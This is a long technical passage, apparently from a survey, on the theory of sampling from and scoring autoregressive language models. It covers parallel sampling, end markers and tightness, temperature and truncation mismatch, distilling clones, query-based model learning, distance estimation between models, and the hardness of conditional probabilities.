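The random order matters because the more randomly chosen positions are fixed, the less the remaining ones depend on each other on average. Suppose each token is guessed without roughly the last θ tokens that sequential generation would have used. For each position, take the total variation distance between the token's distributions with and without those θ tokens. Anari, Gao and Rubinstein prove that the squares of these distances add up to at most about θ · log q/2 on average, where q is the vocabulary size, so about √(nθ) of the guesses fail, ignoring logarithmic factors. At most n/θ rounds can advance by θ positions or more, and every shorter round ends at a failed guess. The total number of rounds is therefore about n/θ + √(nθ), which is smallest when θ is near n^(1/3). For n = 1,000 and θ = 10, both terms are 100.

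Anari, Baronio and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Sampling via Autospeculation*, reduced the number of rounds to about n^(1/2) by accepting or rejecting whole blocks of tokens. Their program draws a block X by choosing all its tokens independently, each from its own distribution given the text so far. Let ν(X) be the probability of drawing X this way and μ(X) its true probability under the model, which the program can compute with one batch of queries to the model. The program accepts X with probability min(1, μ(X)/ν(X)). If it rejects X, it draws a new block Y from μ by splitting the block into two halves and applying the same method to each. It accepts Y with probability max(0, 1 − ν(Y)/μ(Y)) and otherwise draws another Y the same way.

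For example, suppose a block is "a a" or "b b" with probability 1/2 each. Independent draws produce each of the four pairs with probability 1/4. The program always accepts "a a" and "b b" and always rejects the mixed pairs, so half of the first attempts fail. After a failure, it draws one of the two valid blocks and accepts it with probability 1 − (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2, repeating until it accepts one. The total probability of "a a" is 1/4 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/2, which matches its original probability.

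For 1,000 tokens, n^(1/2) is about 32. But the proven bound also contains a factor of log³ n, which is about 330 with natural logarithms, so it guarantees no saving at this length.

No algorithm can reduce the number of rounds to a power of log n for all distributions. Anari, Gao and Rubinstein prove that some distributions require about n^(1/3) rounds, even when each token is a single bit. In their construction, the positions are divided into hidden groups, and the bits in each group must satisfy parity conditions (each requires a sum of bits to be even or odd). Some groups have more conditions than others. A query that fixes too many positions violates the conditions of the most constrained group and yields nothing. If a query fixes fewer positions, the bits in the less constrained groups look like fair coin flips. An algorithm can therefore discover the groups only one at a time.

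*Lower Bounds for Parallel Diffusion Sampling* (Kou and Wang, 2026) uses a similar construction for diffusion models, which generate an output by gradually removing noise. Sampling from some smooth distributions in d dimensions takes about d^(1/3) rounds when the model's answers are approximate.

#### Any-order models as evaluators

Most language models accept only prefixes, so these faster algorithms don't apply to them. The theory also assumes exact or nearly exact answers, and Anari, Gao and Rubinstein warn that trained networks may not provide them. *Optimal Inference Schedules for Masked Diffusion Models* (2025), which studies models that fill in several missing tokens at a time, avoids the issue by analysing the errors from learning and from sampling separately.

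Errors in an any-order model's conditional probabilities can also make a string's likelihood depend on the order used to compute it. Suppose the model gives each of two bits probability 0.5 of being 1. Given that the first bit is 1, it gives the second probability 0.6 of being 1, but given that the second is 1, it gives the first only 0.5. The string 11 then has probability 0.3 left to right and 0.25 right to left. To get a well-defined likelihood, one has to fix the order and use the same order for generation. A left-to-right model has only one order, so it avoids this ambiguity.

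### When a score doesn't match the generator

The product of a text's next-token probabilities is the probability that the generator produces that text only if sampling and likelihood computation use the same next-token distributions, start from the same prompt, and include the end marker.

#### The end marker

Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, define the probability of a text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, times the probability of the end marker after the last one. In the toy model, the text "a b" has probability 0.06. Without the end-marker factor, the product would be 0.3, which is the probability that a text begins with "a b".

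This mistake shows up when one adds the scores of different texts. Without the end marker, the empty text scores 1 and the texts a and b score 0.6 and 0.3, so these three scores add up to 1.9, but the probabilities of all texts can't total more than 1. Another sign of the mistake is that no text scores higher than its own opening.

If a length limit stopped the generator before it produced an end marker, however, the score should not include the end marker's probability. The correct score is the probability of the prefix, because every longer text that starts with that prefix would have been cut to the same output.

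#### Endless texts

Even with the end marker, the probabilities of all finite texts can add up to less than 1. In an example by Du and colleagues, the model chooses a with probability 0.7, b with probability 0.2 and the end marker with probability 0.1, both at the start and after every a. After b, it can only produce another b. The only finite texts are therefore runs of a, with a total probability of

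0.1 · (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + …) = 0.1/0.3 = 1/3.

The other two thirds of the probability goes to texts that never end. In practice, such a model would often reach the length limit.

Making the end marker possible after every prefix doesn't guarantee that every text ends. Du and colleagues construct a recurrent network in which the end marker has probability 1/(eᵗ + 1) after t tokens: 0.5 at the start, then 0.27, 0.12 and so on. These probabilities fall so quickly that finite texts have a total probability of only 0.702. If the end marker instead has probability 1/2, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance that a text has not ended after T steps is 1/2 · 2/3 · … · T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1), which tends to zero.

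Du and colleagues call a model tight if its generated text ends with probability 1. This happens exactly when the end marker's probability at each step, given that the text has not yet ended, either reaches 1 at some step or has an infinite sum over all steps. These probabilities are averages over all prefixes of a given length, so they can be intractable to compute. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives a simpler sufficient condition, which is that the end marker's probability has a lower bound that depends only on the prefix's length and has an infinite sum over all lengths.

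Du and colleagues prove that every transformer with a fixed number of layers passes this test. The vectors that such a network computes stay within a bounded region however long the text is, so the probability of the end marker never falls below some positive constant c. The chance that the text has not ended after T steps is therefore at most (1 − c)ᵀ. But c may be tiny, and if it is one in a million, this bound allows an average length of a million tokens.

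#### Temperature and truncation

Programs often change the rows before drawing from them. Many divide all the scores by a number T, called the temperature, before the softmax. This is the same as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the row to sum to 1. At T = 0.5, the first row of the toy model changes from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The generator then produces the empty text about 2% of the time, but a scorer that uses the original row gives it a probability of 10%.

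For longer texts, raising such a score to the power 1/T and dividing by a common constant doesn't correct it, because the rescaling factor differs from row to row. With T = 0.5, "a b end" has probability 0.06²/(0.46 · 0.38 · 0.38), or about 0.054. The factors in the denominator are the sums of the squared probabilities in the three rows.

Nucleus sampling, another common setting, removes unlikely tokens altogether. As *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) describes the rule, the program keeps the most probable tokens, in decreasing order, until their total probability reaches a threshold. It then rescales their probabilities and draws from these tokens. With a threshold of 0.85, the toy model's first row keeps a and b, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and the other two rows keep all their tokens. The probability of "a b end" rises from 0.06 to 0.067, and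 the empty text becomes impossible.

With a threshold of 0.7, nucleus sampling removes the end marker from all three rows. If this happens after every prefix, generation never stops, even if the original model is tight. Du and colleagues therefore list nucleus sampling among the systems for which a theory of endless texts is useful.

It is easy to test whether a scorer uses the generator's settings. For every token of a generated text, record the negative logarithm of its probability according to the scorer, and compare the average with the value one would expect from the scorer's rows. For the toy model's first row, the expected value is

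0.6 · 0.51 + 0.3 · 1.20 + 0.1 · 2.30 ≈ 0.90.

At a temperature of 0.5, the generator picks likely tokens too often, so the average is only about 0.69. With rows like this one, a hundred tokens are usually enough to show the difference.

To fix the mismatch, the scorer should apply the same temperature and truncation to every row before looking up the next token. The truncated rows may be useless for scoring texts from other sources, such as human authors, because a single token outside the retained set gives the whole text probability zero and log-probability minus infinity.

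### Reasoning before each symbol

A language model's next-token probabilities are exact for its own distribution, but they may poorly approximate those of the uniform distribution over the solutions of a hard problem. To match the uniform distribution, the model must in effect compute how many solutions extend each prefix, and a single pass through a transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to do this. Xu and Sato cite earlier work showing that such a pass can compute no more than constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with majority gates.

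Chain of thought relaxes this limit. The model samples intermediate tokens as a scratchpad before it produces the next symbol of its answer. Xu and Sato prove that, for some self-reducible problems, a transformer with polynomially many reasoning tokens can approximate, to any desired relative accuracy, every next-symbol probability of the uniform distribution over solutions.

Their proof uses a 2024 result by Nowak and colleagues that a chain-of-thought transformer can simulate any randomised polynomial-time program and reproduce its output distribution exactly. The transformer can therefore run an approximate counter in its scratchpad and use it to choose each symbol of the answer, as in the descent with a counter. Every next-symbol probability is within a relative error of ε if each estimated extension count has a relative error of at most ε/(2 + ε), which is about 0.5% for ε = 0.01.

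Xu and Sato contrast this with "latent thought", in which the model passes its internal vectors through the network repeatedly instead of writing tokens, and makes no random choices. If latent thought could compute all the next-symbol probabilities accurately, multiplying them along one solution and taking the reciprocal would give a deterministic approximate counter. Xu and Sato assume that some self-reducible problems have a randomised approximate counter but no deterministic one. Under that assumption, latent thought cannot compute the probabilities accurately for these problems. The assumption is unproved, though it fits what is known about DNF formulas, for which nobody has found a deterministic approximate counter.

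The theorem shows that suitable network weights exist, not that training will find them. Xu and Sato also trained small transformers to draw random colourings of graphs with three vertices and five colours. The chain-of-thought model learned from records of a random walk that recolours one vertex at a time, including rejected proposals. Its output was closer to uniform than that of a latent-thought model, which concentrated on a smaller set of colourings. But such a graph has at most 125 colourings, so the experiment is a weak test of the method on large instances.

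Chain of thought also makes the probability of a final answer harder to compute. The next-token probabilities still give the exact probability of a particular scratchpad followed by a particular answer, but different scratchpads can lead to the same answer, so the answer's total probability is a sum over all of them (see "Questions that next-token probabilities do not answer").

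## Judging a clone's likelihoods

A clone computes the exact probability of any text under its own distribution, but its users usually want the target's probabilities. If the clone fits the target very closely, its scores are good substitutes for the target's on texts that the target typically produces, but they can still be wrong by any factor on texts that the target rarely produces.

### Training on text alone

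A clone can learn to return probabilities from a target that returns only text. Its developer collects texts from the target and adjusts the clone's weights to reduce the average of −log q(y), where q(y) is the clone's probability for a text y. This average is called the loss. If p is the target's distribution, the average over all of the target's outputs is

H(p) + KL(p‖q),

as Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) recall in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*. H(p) is the target's entropy, the average of −log p(y). It doesn't depend on the clone, so reducing the loss means reducing the KL divergence, even though nobody has computed p(y) for a single text.

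The chain rule turns this into a task for individual tokens. The logarithm of p(y)/q(y) is a sum with one term per position, and averaging it over the target's texts gives

KL(p‖q) = Σₜ E[KL(p(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ q(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁))],

where E is the average over prefixes that the target produces. Learning to predict the next token in the target's texts therefore also brings the distribution over whole texts closer to the target's.

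Suppose the toy model from the previous section is the target. Its first row is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the clone's is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The divergence between these rows is 0.023 nats. After the prefix "a", the target's row is 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 and the clone's is 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so the divergence is 0.030 nats. The target's texts begin with "a" 60% of the time, so the second row adds 0.018 nats to the total divergence. An error after a prefix that the target produces once in a billion texts adds almost nothing.

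If the target also returns its next-token probabilities, the clone can learn from the whole distribution at each position instead of a single sampled token. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) calls this soft distillation and calls training on sampled text hard distillation. Both minimise the same divergence when the prefixes come from the target, but a full distribution carries much more information than one sample from it.

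A clone's loss alone doesn't show how good the clone is. A loss of 2.30 nats per token could come from a perfect clone of a target with entropy 2.30, or from a clone that diverges by 0.30 from a target with entropy 2.00. Someone with only samples can still compare two clones, because the difference between their losses on new text estimates the difference between their divergences. Estimating either divergence by itself requires some access to the target's probabilities.

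### Accuracy on typical texts

The ratio q(y)/p(y) measures how far the clone misjudges a text. Averaged over the target's outputs, its distance from 1 is

Σ p(y) · |1 − q(y)/p(y)| = Σ |p(y) − q(y)|,

where both sums run over the texts that the target can produce. The second sum is at most twice the total variation distance. By Markov's inequality, the share of outputs that the clone misjudges by half or more (scoring them at no more than 0.5 or at least 1.5 times their true probability) is therefore at most four times the distance.

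Suppose the clone has a divergence of 0.00001 nats per token and the texts are 200 tokens long. The total is 0.002 nats, so by Pinsker's inequality the distance is at most √0.001, or 0.032. The clone's likelihoods are therefore off by half or more on at most 13% of the target's outputs. With 0.001 nats per token, the distance is at most 0.32 and the bound on that share is 126%, which rules nothing out.

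We can still bound how often larger errors occur. The average of ln(p/q) over all outputs, counting it as zero for those the clone doesn't score too low, is at most the KL divergence plus the total variation distance, because ln x ≤ x − 1. For the second clone, this bound is about 0.52. If a score is too low by a factor of ten or more, ln(p/q) is at least ln 10, or about 2.30, so this can happen for at most 22% of outputs. At most 3.5% of outputs can have a score that is too high by such a factor.

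These bounds cover the worst case. If the errors at different positions were small and roughly independent, ln(p/q) would be approximately normal, with a variance of twice the divergence. The first clone would then misjudge the likelihood of almost no outputs by half or more, and the second would do so for about 39% of outputs.

A divergence of 0.001 nats per token is very small. Price and colleagues ran identical weights in two serving programs and compared the log-probabilities of single tokens in a story. Where both programs gave the token a positive probability, the differences had a standard deviation of 0.051. For small differences, the divergence is about half their mean square, or 0.0013 nats per token. A clone as close to its target as these two copies are to each other would therefore still get many individual likelihoods wrong by half.

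The second clone's log-probability for a 200-token text is typically off by about 0.6 nats. If the text has a log-probability of −400, an error of that size hardly affects a judgement of how typical the text is, or a comparison with a text that scores −450. It does matter when we need the probability itself, for example to estimate how many runs the target would take to produce the text.

### Rare texts

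Suppose a text z has probability 10⁻³⁰ under the target, and a clone outputs z with probability 10⁻⁶ but otherwise behaves exactly like the target. The clone's total variation distance and KL divergence from the target are both at most about 10⁻⁶, yet the probability it assigns to z is too high by a factor of 10²⁴.

A clone can also give z far too low a probability. If that probability is 10⁻¹³⁰, the error adds only 10⁻³⁰ · ln(10¹⁰⁰), or about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ nats, to the divergence. No test on the target's outputs would find either error, because z practically never appears among them.

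Texts from other sources are often rare in this sense. A page by a human author may contain a few words that the target would almost never generate, and after them the clone is predicting from a prefix unlike any in its training data. The clone's score for the page is still the exact probability under its own distribution, but a small divergence on the target's texts is no evidence that the target would give the page a similar score.

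### Easy to evaluate, hard to learn

So far we have taken the clone's divergence from the target as given. Reaching a small divergence can be infeasible even when the target's next-token probabilities are easy to compute.

A probabilistic finite automaton has a fixed set of states. At each step it outputs a symbol and moves to another state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. To evaluate a string, a program tracks how likely each state is given the symbols so far and updates these numbers after every symbol. With 200 states, each update takes at most about 40,000 multiplications.

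Suppose an automaton outputs 100 fair random bits and then a final bit. The final bit is the parity of a secret subset of the first 100 (1 if the subset contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise), but the automaton flips it with probability 0.1. The automaton only has to track its position and the parity so far, which takes about 200 states. Every next-token probability is 1/2 for the first 100 bits, and 0.9 or 0.1 for the last.

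Anyone who knows the subset can write down this evaluator. Finding the subset from samples is the noisy parity problem. Without the random flips, each sample would be a linear equation for the subset, and a little more than 100 samples would usually determine it. The flips make some of the equations wrong, and combining equations also combines their errors. A few hundred samples still contain enough information to identify the subset, but no known algorithm extracts it in polynomial time, and trying all 2¹⁰⁰ subsets would take far too long.

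A good evaluator for this distribution would solve the problem, since comparing its probabilities for the two possible last bits reveals the parity of any given 100 bits. Kearns and colleagues use the hardness of noisy parity to show that probabilistic finite automata are not efficiently learnable if the learner must output an evaluator. When the learner may output any generator, they show hardness only for a much more powerful class, the distributions generated by polynomial-size circuits. A generator produces its own 100 bits, so it need not reveal the parity of bits that someone else has chosen. An autoregressive clone is always an evaluator as well as a generator, so the hardness result for evaluators applies to it.

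The loss barely reflects the failure. A clone that predicts the first 100 bits correctly but assigns probability 1/2 to each value of the last bit has a divergence of 0.37 nats, or 0.0036 per token. Yet it scores nine tenths of the outputs too low by a factor of 1.8 and the rest too high by a factor of five.

### Learning from chosen prefixes

The same problem becomes easy if the learner may choose the prefix. To find out whether bit 7 belongs to the secret subset, it supplies a 100-bit prefix in which only bit 7 is 1 and asks for a continuation. The continuation is 1 with probability 0.9 if bit 7 is in the subset and 0.1 if it isn't. A majority vote over 15 continuations is wrong about three times in 100,000, so 1,500 queries (15 per bit) recover the whole subset with probability above 99%. The target would produce each of these prefixes on its own with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so choosing prefixes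 gives the learner information about rare texts that ordinary samples leave out.

Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, prove that such queries are enough to learn a large class of distributions, those of low rank. Rank is defined using a table for each prefix length, with a column for every prefix of that length and a row for every continuation. The entries are the probabilities of the continuations given the prefixes. The distribution has rank S if, in every such table, all the columns are linear combinations of at most S of them. Every hidden Markov model with S states, a close relative of the automata above, meets this condition. The algorithm samples continuations of chosen prefixes and learns a distribution within any desired total variation distance of the target, in time polynomial in the rank, alphabet size, text length and inverse of the distance.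 Earlier work by Kakade, Krishnamurthy, Mahajan and Zhang needed an extra condition on the target.

For each length, the learner finds a small set of reference prefixes whose continuation probabilities can be combined to give those of any other prefix of that length. While generating, it keeps only the coefficients of the current combination, and after each token it converts them into coefficients for the next reference set. Small errors in these conversions would grow exponentially with the length of the text. Liu and Moitra prevent this by projecting the result of each step onto the nearest valid distribution in KL divergence.

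Low rank in this sense is a strong assumption for real language models. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) instead assumes that a table of log-probabilities has low rank, which earlier experiments found to be approximately true of many current models. Samples alone are again not enough, since models of rank 2 can already express noisy parity. The paper's polynomial-time algorithm needs stronger queries than Liu and Moitra's, because the target must return its next-token probabilities after any prefix.

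For large models the theorem is so far a proof of principle, because it requires the approximation error to fall much faster with rank than it does in practice. The error of a rank-d approximation must be at most 1/dᶜ for a sufficiently large constant c. On OLMo2-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, Golowich and colleagues measured a decay of about 1/d^0.1, so halving the error would take about a thousand times the rank. A simplified version of the algorithm did learn a rank-4,000 model from a very small story-writing model, and the learned model's output was readable, if clumsy.

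### Estimating the target's probability for one text

Prefix continuation also helps check a finished clone. Suppose the target returns only text but will continue any prefix. To estimate the target's probability p(y) for a text y, the program supplies the first t − 1 tokens of y, draws many continuations, and records the share that begin with the t-th token of y. It repeats this for every position t. The product of these shares estimates p(y), just as the product of branch shares estimated 1/N in "Estimating a count with a sampler". Each continuation needs to be only one token long.

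For a text of 20 tokens, each with probability at least 0.2, sampling k continuations per position gives each share a relative variance of at most 4/k, and the product a relative variance of at most about 80/k. With k = 32,000, the relative standard deviation is at most about 5%, so by Chebyshev's inequality the estimate is within 10% of the true value with probability at least 3/4. This takes 640,000 one-token continuations in total. If every token has probability exactly 0.2, the text has probability 0.2²⁰, and it would take an average of about 10¹⁴ whole samples to see it once.

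As with small branch shares, unlikely tokens need more draws (about 400,000 for a token with probability 0.001, to reach a standard deviation of 5%), and a fixed number of draws may give a share of zero. In *Tolerant Testing of High-Dimensional Samplers with Subcube Conditioning*, Kumar, Meel and Pote (2023) avoid zero shares by drawing at each position until the right symbol has appeared a set number of times. That number is 4n/ε² for a text of n symbols and a relative error of ε. For the 20-token text and a 10% error, this means 8,000 appearances per position, or an average of at most 800,000 continuations in total. The estimate then falls within that error with probability at least 2/3.

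The number of continuations needed per text grows with the square of its length, because a longer text has more positions and each position needs a more accurate estimate. *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples* (Adar, 2025) proves that this growth is unavoidable. For strings of n bits, any method that estimates the probabilities of most outputs to within a factor 1 ± ε needs on the order of n²/ε² continuations per string.

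Separate estimates for different texts may be inconsistent and may not sum to 1 over all texts. Adar's algorithm therefore stores its estimate for each prefix and reuses it for any other text that starts with the same prefix. All its answers then belong to a single distribution, whose expected KL divergence from the target is of order ε². In effect, the algorithm builds a clone but computes only the branches needed for the texts it is asked about.

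#### Without prefix continuation

If the target returns only whole texts, a user can compute the clone's loss on them and compare how often the two models produce texts with some property, such as a certain length or word. A clear difference in these frequencies shows that the clone is wrong and gives a lower bound on the total variation distance. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the clone is right. For example, if the target is uniform over a random half of all 100-bit strings and the clone is uniform over all of them, the clone gives each of the target's outputs half its true probability, but whole samples would not reveal this in practice (see "Checking that the equivalence applies").

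Asking the target to continue a passage also does not sample from the distribution of its own text after that passage. If an interface accepts only complete user messages, a request such as "continue this passage" becomes part of the prompt, and the reply comes from the distribution given that request.

### Estimating the distance between clone and target

Checking one text at a time leaves open how the clone does overall. The total variation distance answers this, and it is an average that a program can estimate:

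TV(p, q) = average over the target's outputs y of max(0, 1 − q(y)/p(y)).

Only outputs to which the clone gives too little probability contribute to the average. For the five-solution formula, take the uniform distribution as the target and the fair-coin program from the first section as the clone. The clone gives 110 and 111 probability 1/8 instead of 1/5, a relative shortfall of 0.375, and gives the other three solutions too much. The average over the five solutions is 2/5 · 0.375 = 0.15, the same distance found before.

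CubeProbeEst, the distance estimator by Bhattacharyya and colleagues mentioned in "Checking that the equivalence applies", works this way. It takes on the order of 1/ζ² outputs from an unknown sampler, where ζ is the allowed error in the distance. For each output, it estimates the sampler's probability bit by bit and looks up the exact probability under a known distribution. It then averages the shortfalls. To check a clone, we use the clone as the known distribution and the target as the unknown sampler.

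At each position, the program draws samples until the right bit has appeared a set number of times. It adds up a random waiting time for every draw and uses the total to estimate that bit's share. This method is due to Huber, and the distribution of its relative error doesn't depend on the true share. Errors at different positions partly cancel, as in Jerrum's proof for matchings, so a single output takes about n²/ζ² samples and all outputs together take about n²/ζ⁴, ignoring logarithms.

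This total holds on average even when some bits are unlikely. A bit with probability s takes about 1/s times as many draws, but it occurs in only a fraction s of the outputs. Each possible symbol therefore contributes equally to the average number of draws, which is proportional to the number of possible symbols. That number is 2 for bits, 20 for a model that draws from its 20 most likely tokens, and 100,000 for one that draws from its full vocabulary of that size.

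CubeProbeEst needs only prefix conditioning, although its theorem lets the tester fix any chosen bits. To estimate the probability of an output x, the algorithm fixes only x₁…xᵢ₋₁ and looks at the next bit. Kumar and colleagues point out that their own tester, which compares two unknown samplers, also needs only prefix conditioning.

#### Tests on ordering problems

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tried CubeProbeEst on three programs that draw random linear extensions. A linear extension is an ordering of items that respects given constraints, such as "a comes before b". The known distribution was uniform, and its probabilities came from an exact counter.

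Results are published for 13 of the 90 instances. These 13 have between 11 and 41 free bits and took between 3.4 and 48 million samples each. The sampler LxtSTS was closest to uniform on 69 of the 90 instances. LxtQuickSampler was furthest from uniform on 48, with estimated distances of up to 0.33 in the published results.

However, the experiments allowed an error of 0.3, and nearly all the published estimates are smaller than that, so the guarantee doesn't rule out that most of these samplers were exactly uniform. The estimates may well be more accurate than guaranteed, and the differences between samplers were fairly consistent. But reducing the allowed error to 0.1 would take about 80 times as many samples.

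#### Cheaper estimates

*Improved Bounds for High-Dimensional Equivalence and Product Testing using Subcube Queries* (Adar, Fischer and Levi, 2024) gives a test that distinguishes an exact copy from a distribution at distance ε or more, using only about n/ε² samples for n-bit strings. A learned clone is almost never an exact copy, though, so estimating the distance is usually more informative than a yes-or-no test.

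Price and colleagues reduced the work needed for that estimate. They score many outputs roughly, using few continuations per position, and then estimate the remaining error on fewer outputs, which they score more and more carefully. The corrections are small and vary little, so only a few outputs need the most careful scoring. For texts of n tokens with at most K possible tokens at each position, the total work is about n²K/ε².

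If both models return exact next-token probabilities, the estimate is much simpler. The program draws texts from the target, scores each under both models, and averages the shortfalls. Scoring 738 texts is enough to estimate the distance to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, regardless of their length or the vocabulary size.

| What the target returns | Queries needed to estimate the distance to within ε, up to constants and logarithms |
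|---|---|
| Exact next-token probabilities | n/ε² |
| Sampled continuations of any prefix | n²K/ε² |
| Whole texts only | exponential in n in the worst case |

In a simulation by Price and colleagues with 128-bit strings, using sampled continuations took about 600 times as many queries as using exact probabilities to reach a typical error of 0.05. Real text is harder because some tokens are very unlikely. In the 500-token texts they studied, the least likely token typically had a probability of about 0.0008, so each position needs well over a thousand continuations. Even with 250,000 continuations per text, a simple version of the method recovered less than a third of the true distance.

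### What public interfaces return

It therefore matters whether a target's interface returns token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the probability of every possible next token. For models available only as a service, practice was mixed in 2026. Price and colleagues write that many interfaces return these numbers, while *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* notes that many interfaces to closed models do not. A user who wants to check a clone also needs to know whether the service returns probabilities for tokens the user supplies or only for those it generates, and whether it will continue an unfinished reply.

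Published probabilities can also differ from those that the generator uses. Price and colleagues compared two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, each of which has a function that scores a complete text in one call. When they applied each function to texts the same program had just generated, SGLang's gave 37% of them probability zero, and vLLM's 0.6%. The programs restricted each draw to the 20 most likely tokens, but scoring used a slightly different calculation from generation, so some generated tokens were outside the top 20 when scored. They fixed this by running the generator again, forcing it to choose the tokens of the given text, and recording the probability it computed at each step. No text then got probability zero.

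Even with faithful scores, the two programs sampled from noticeably different distributions. Both ran the same weights of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, but on a story prompt the distance between these distributions was 0.586 for texts of 500 tokens. Half of this came from texts containing a token that one program had cut off, which makes the KL divergence infinite. The distance fell to 0.45 when both programs kept the 100 most likely tokens, and to 0.37 for a coding prompt with the original cutoff. The distance also depended on how many requests the programs processed together.

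A busy server can also return different scores for identical queries. This noise inflates the estimated distance between two models, and even the estimated distance between a model and itself is positive. Averaging repeated scores removes most of the excess. A difference that remains, like the one between vLLM and SGLang, is real. A clone's target is therefore a particular model run in a particular serving program with particular settings, and likelihoods that closely match one target may not match another with the same weights.

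## Questions that next-token probabilities do not answer

Suppose a clone returns exactly the same next-token probabilities as its target. It can compute the probability of any complete token sequence, but many questions are about a set of texts, such as all those that end with a given word. The probability of a set is the sum of its members' probabilities. Whether a program can compute that sum depends largely on which part of the text the question specifies.

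### Fixed openings and fixed endings

A fixed opening is easy, because the model can multiply the probabilities of the given tokens or continue from them directly.

The total probability of a range of texts in alphabetical order is also easy to compute. In the toy model with the tokens a and b, the texts before "a b" are the empty text (0.1), the text "a" (0.6 · 0.2 = 0.12) and everything that begins with "a a" (0.6 · 0.3 = 0.18), for a total of 0.40. For a longer text, the program adds up a few entries from each row along its path. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Fortnow that the distributions with efficiently computable next-token probabilities are exactly those with efficiently computable running totals of this kind.

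The probability of a fixed ending is much harder to compute. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of texts that end in the word "love". With 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁹⁵ combinations of the first 19 tokens. Each may give "love" a different probability, so the exact calculation is a sum over all of them. The same kind of sum arises when a request fixes the exact length or number of syllables, requires a word to appear somewhere later, or supplies the text on both sides of a gap.

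Generating text under such a condition requires these sums at every step. The correct probability of the next token is its ordinary probability, times the probability of meeting the condition after adding it, divided by the probability of meeting the condition before adding it. For example, suppose a model starts with a or b with equal probability, and its text ends in "love" 1% of the time after a and 9% of the time after b. Overall, 5% of texts end in "love", so the correct probability of starting with b under this condition is 0.5 · 0.09/0.05 = 0.9.

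Models with a small memory are an exception. If the next token depends only on the previous one, the continuation mass depends only on the last token and the number of tokens left, so a program can compute it by working backwards from the end of the text. For 1,000 possible tokens and texts of 100 tokens, this takes about 10⁸ multiplications. A transformer's next token can depend on the entire prefix, so every prefix may have its own continuation mass.

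### A model that stops early on solutions

Pachet and Roy (2026) prove in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that a general shortcut is unlikely to exist. Given a CNF formula with m variables, they construct a model with five tokens: 0, 1, two fillers and the end marker.

1. Write m random bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2.
2. If the bits satisfy the formula, write the end marker.
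3. If they don't, write one of the two fillers, each with probability 1/2, and then the end marker.

Every next-token probability is easy to compute, because the only real work is checking the bits against the formula. If the formula has N solutions, the probability that the text stops right after the bits is

N/2ᵐ.

For the five-solution formula, this probability is 5/8. A program that could compute it for every formula could also count the solutions, by multiplying the probability by 2ᵐ. So computing the exact probability that a text has a given length is #P-hard.

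Computing the exact probability that a text has a given length is #P-hard, and the same is true for metre and gap-filling, because both include length as a special case. If every token counts as one syllable, a line of K syllables is a text of K tokens. A gap-filling request can fix the total length and the end marker and leave everything else blank.

Conditioning on the early stop also changes the model's next-token probabilities. It makes the five solutions equally likely, which raises the probability that the first bit is 1 from 1/2 to 3/5, as in the table of extension counts in the first section. Sampling exactly under this condition means drawing uniformly random solutions of a CNF formula, and there is very probably no efficient way to do this.

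#### The most probable text

The same construction shows that finding the most probable text is NP-hard. A solution followed by the end marker has probability 2⁻ᵐ. Each text with a filler has half that probability, because the two fillers are equally likely. The most probable text therefore stops after m bits exactly when the formula has a solution. For the five-solution formula, five texts have probability 1/8 and six have probability 1/16.

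Finding a nearly optimal text is also hard. If the model writes k random filler bits after a non-solution instead of one filler, each text with a solution becomes 2ᵏ times as probable as each text without one. With k = 10 this ratio is 1,024, so finding a text within a factor of 1,000 of the most probable one is NP-hard.

These are worst-case results for models built around a formula, and a trained model may be easier to handle. But *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) proves that finding the most probable response is NP-hard even when the next-token rule is simple, with token scores that are weighted sums of given features.

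### Estimates within a constant factor

Even an estimate of continuation masses within a factor of two, which would be enough for many purposes, is hard to compute in general. In the formula model, the probability of stopping after m bits is positive exactly when the formula has a solution. An efficient general approximate counter for continuation masses would therefore decide satisfiability, as would one for CNF formulas, so neither exists unless NP = RP.

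A softmax never returns exactly zero, but this changes little. Suppose the model stops after a non-solution with probability 2⁻²ᵐ instead of zero. For m = 100, the probability of an early stop is then about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ if there is no solution and at least about 8 × 10⁻³¹ if there is one, so even a very rough estimate would distinguish the two cases.

This is consistent with the 1986 theorem. The model can sample from all its texts after any prefix, but applying the theorem would require a sampler for only the texts that stop early. Kearns and colleagues' circuit also lacked this kind of sampler.

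### Training a new model for the condition

Training a new clone to generate only texts with the required property does not always avoid these sums. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) proves that matching the conditional distribution exactly is sometimes infeasible. In the paper's example, a model writes an instance of an NP-hard problem followed by a proposed solution, and the condition is that the solution is correct. An autoregressive model of the texts that meet this condition would give an instance a positive probability if and only if the instance has a solution. Computing that model's next-token probabilities in polynomial time would therefore decide the problem in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP.

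Lin, Jaech and colleagues pointed out in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (2021) that a model that spends polynomial time on each symbol cannot represent a distribution whose next-symbol probabilities cannot be computed in polynomial time. Kim and colleagues build on this work.

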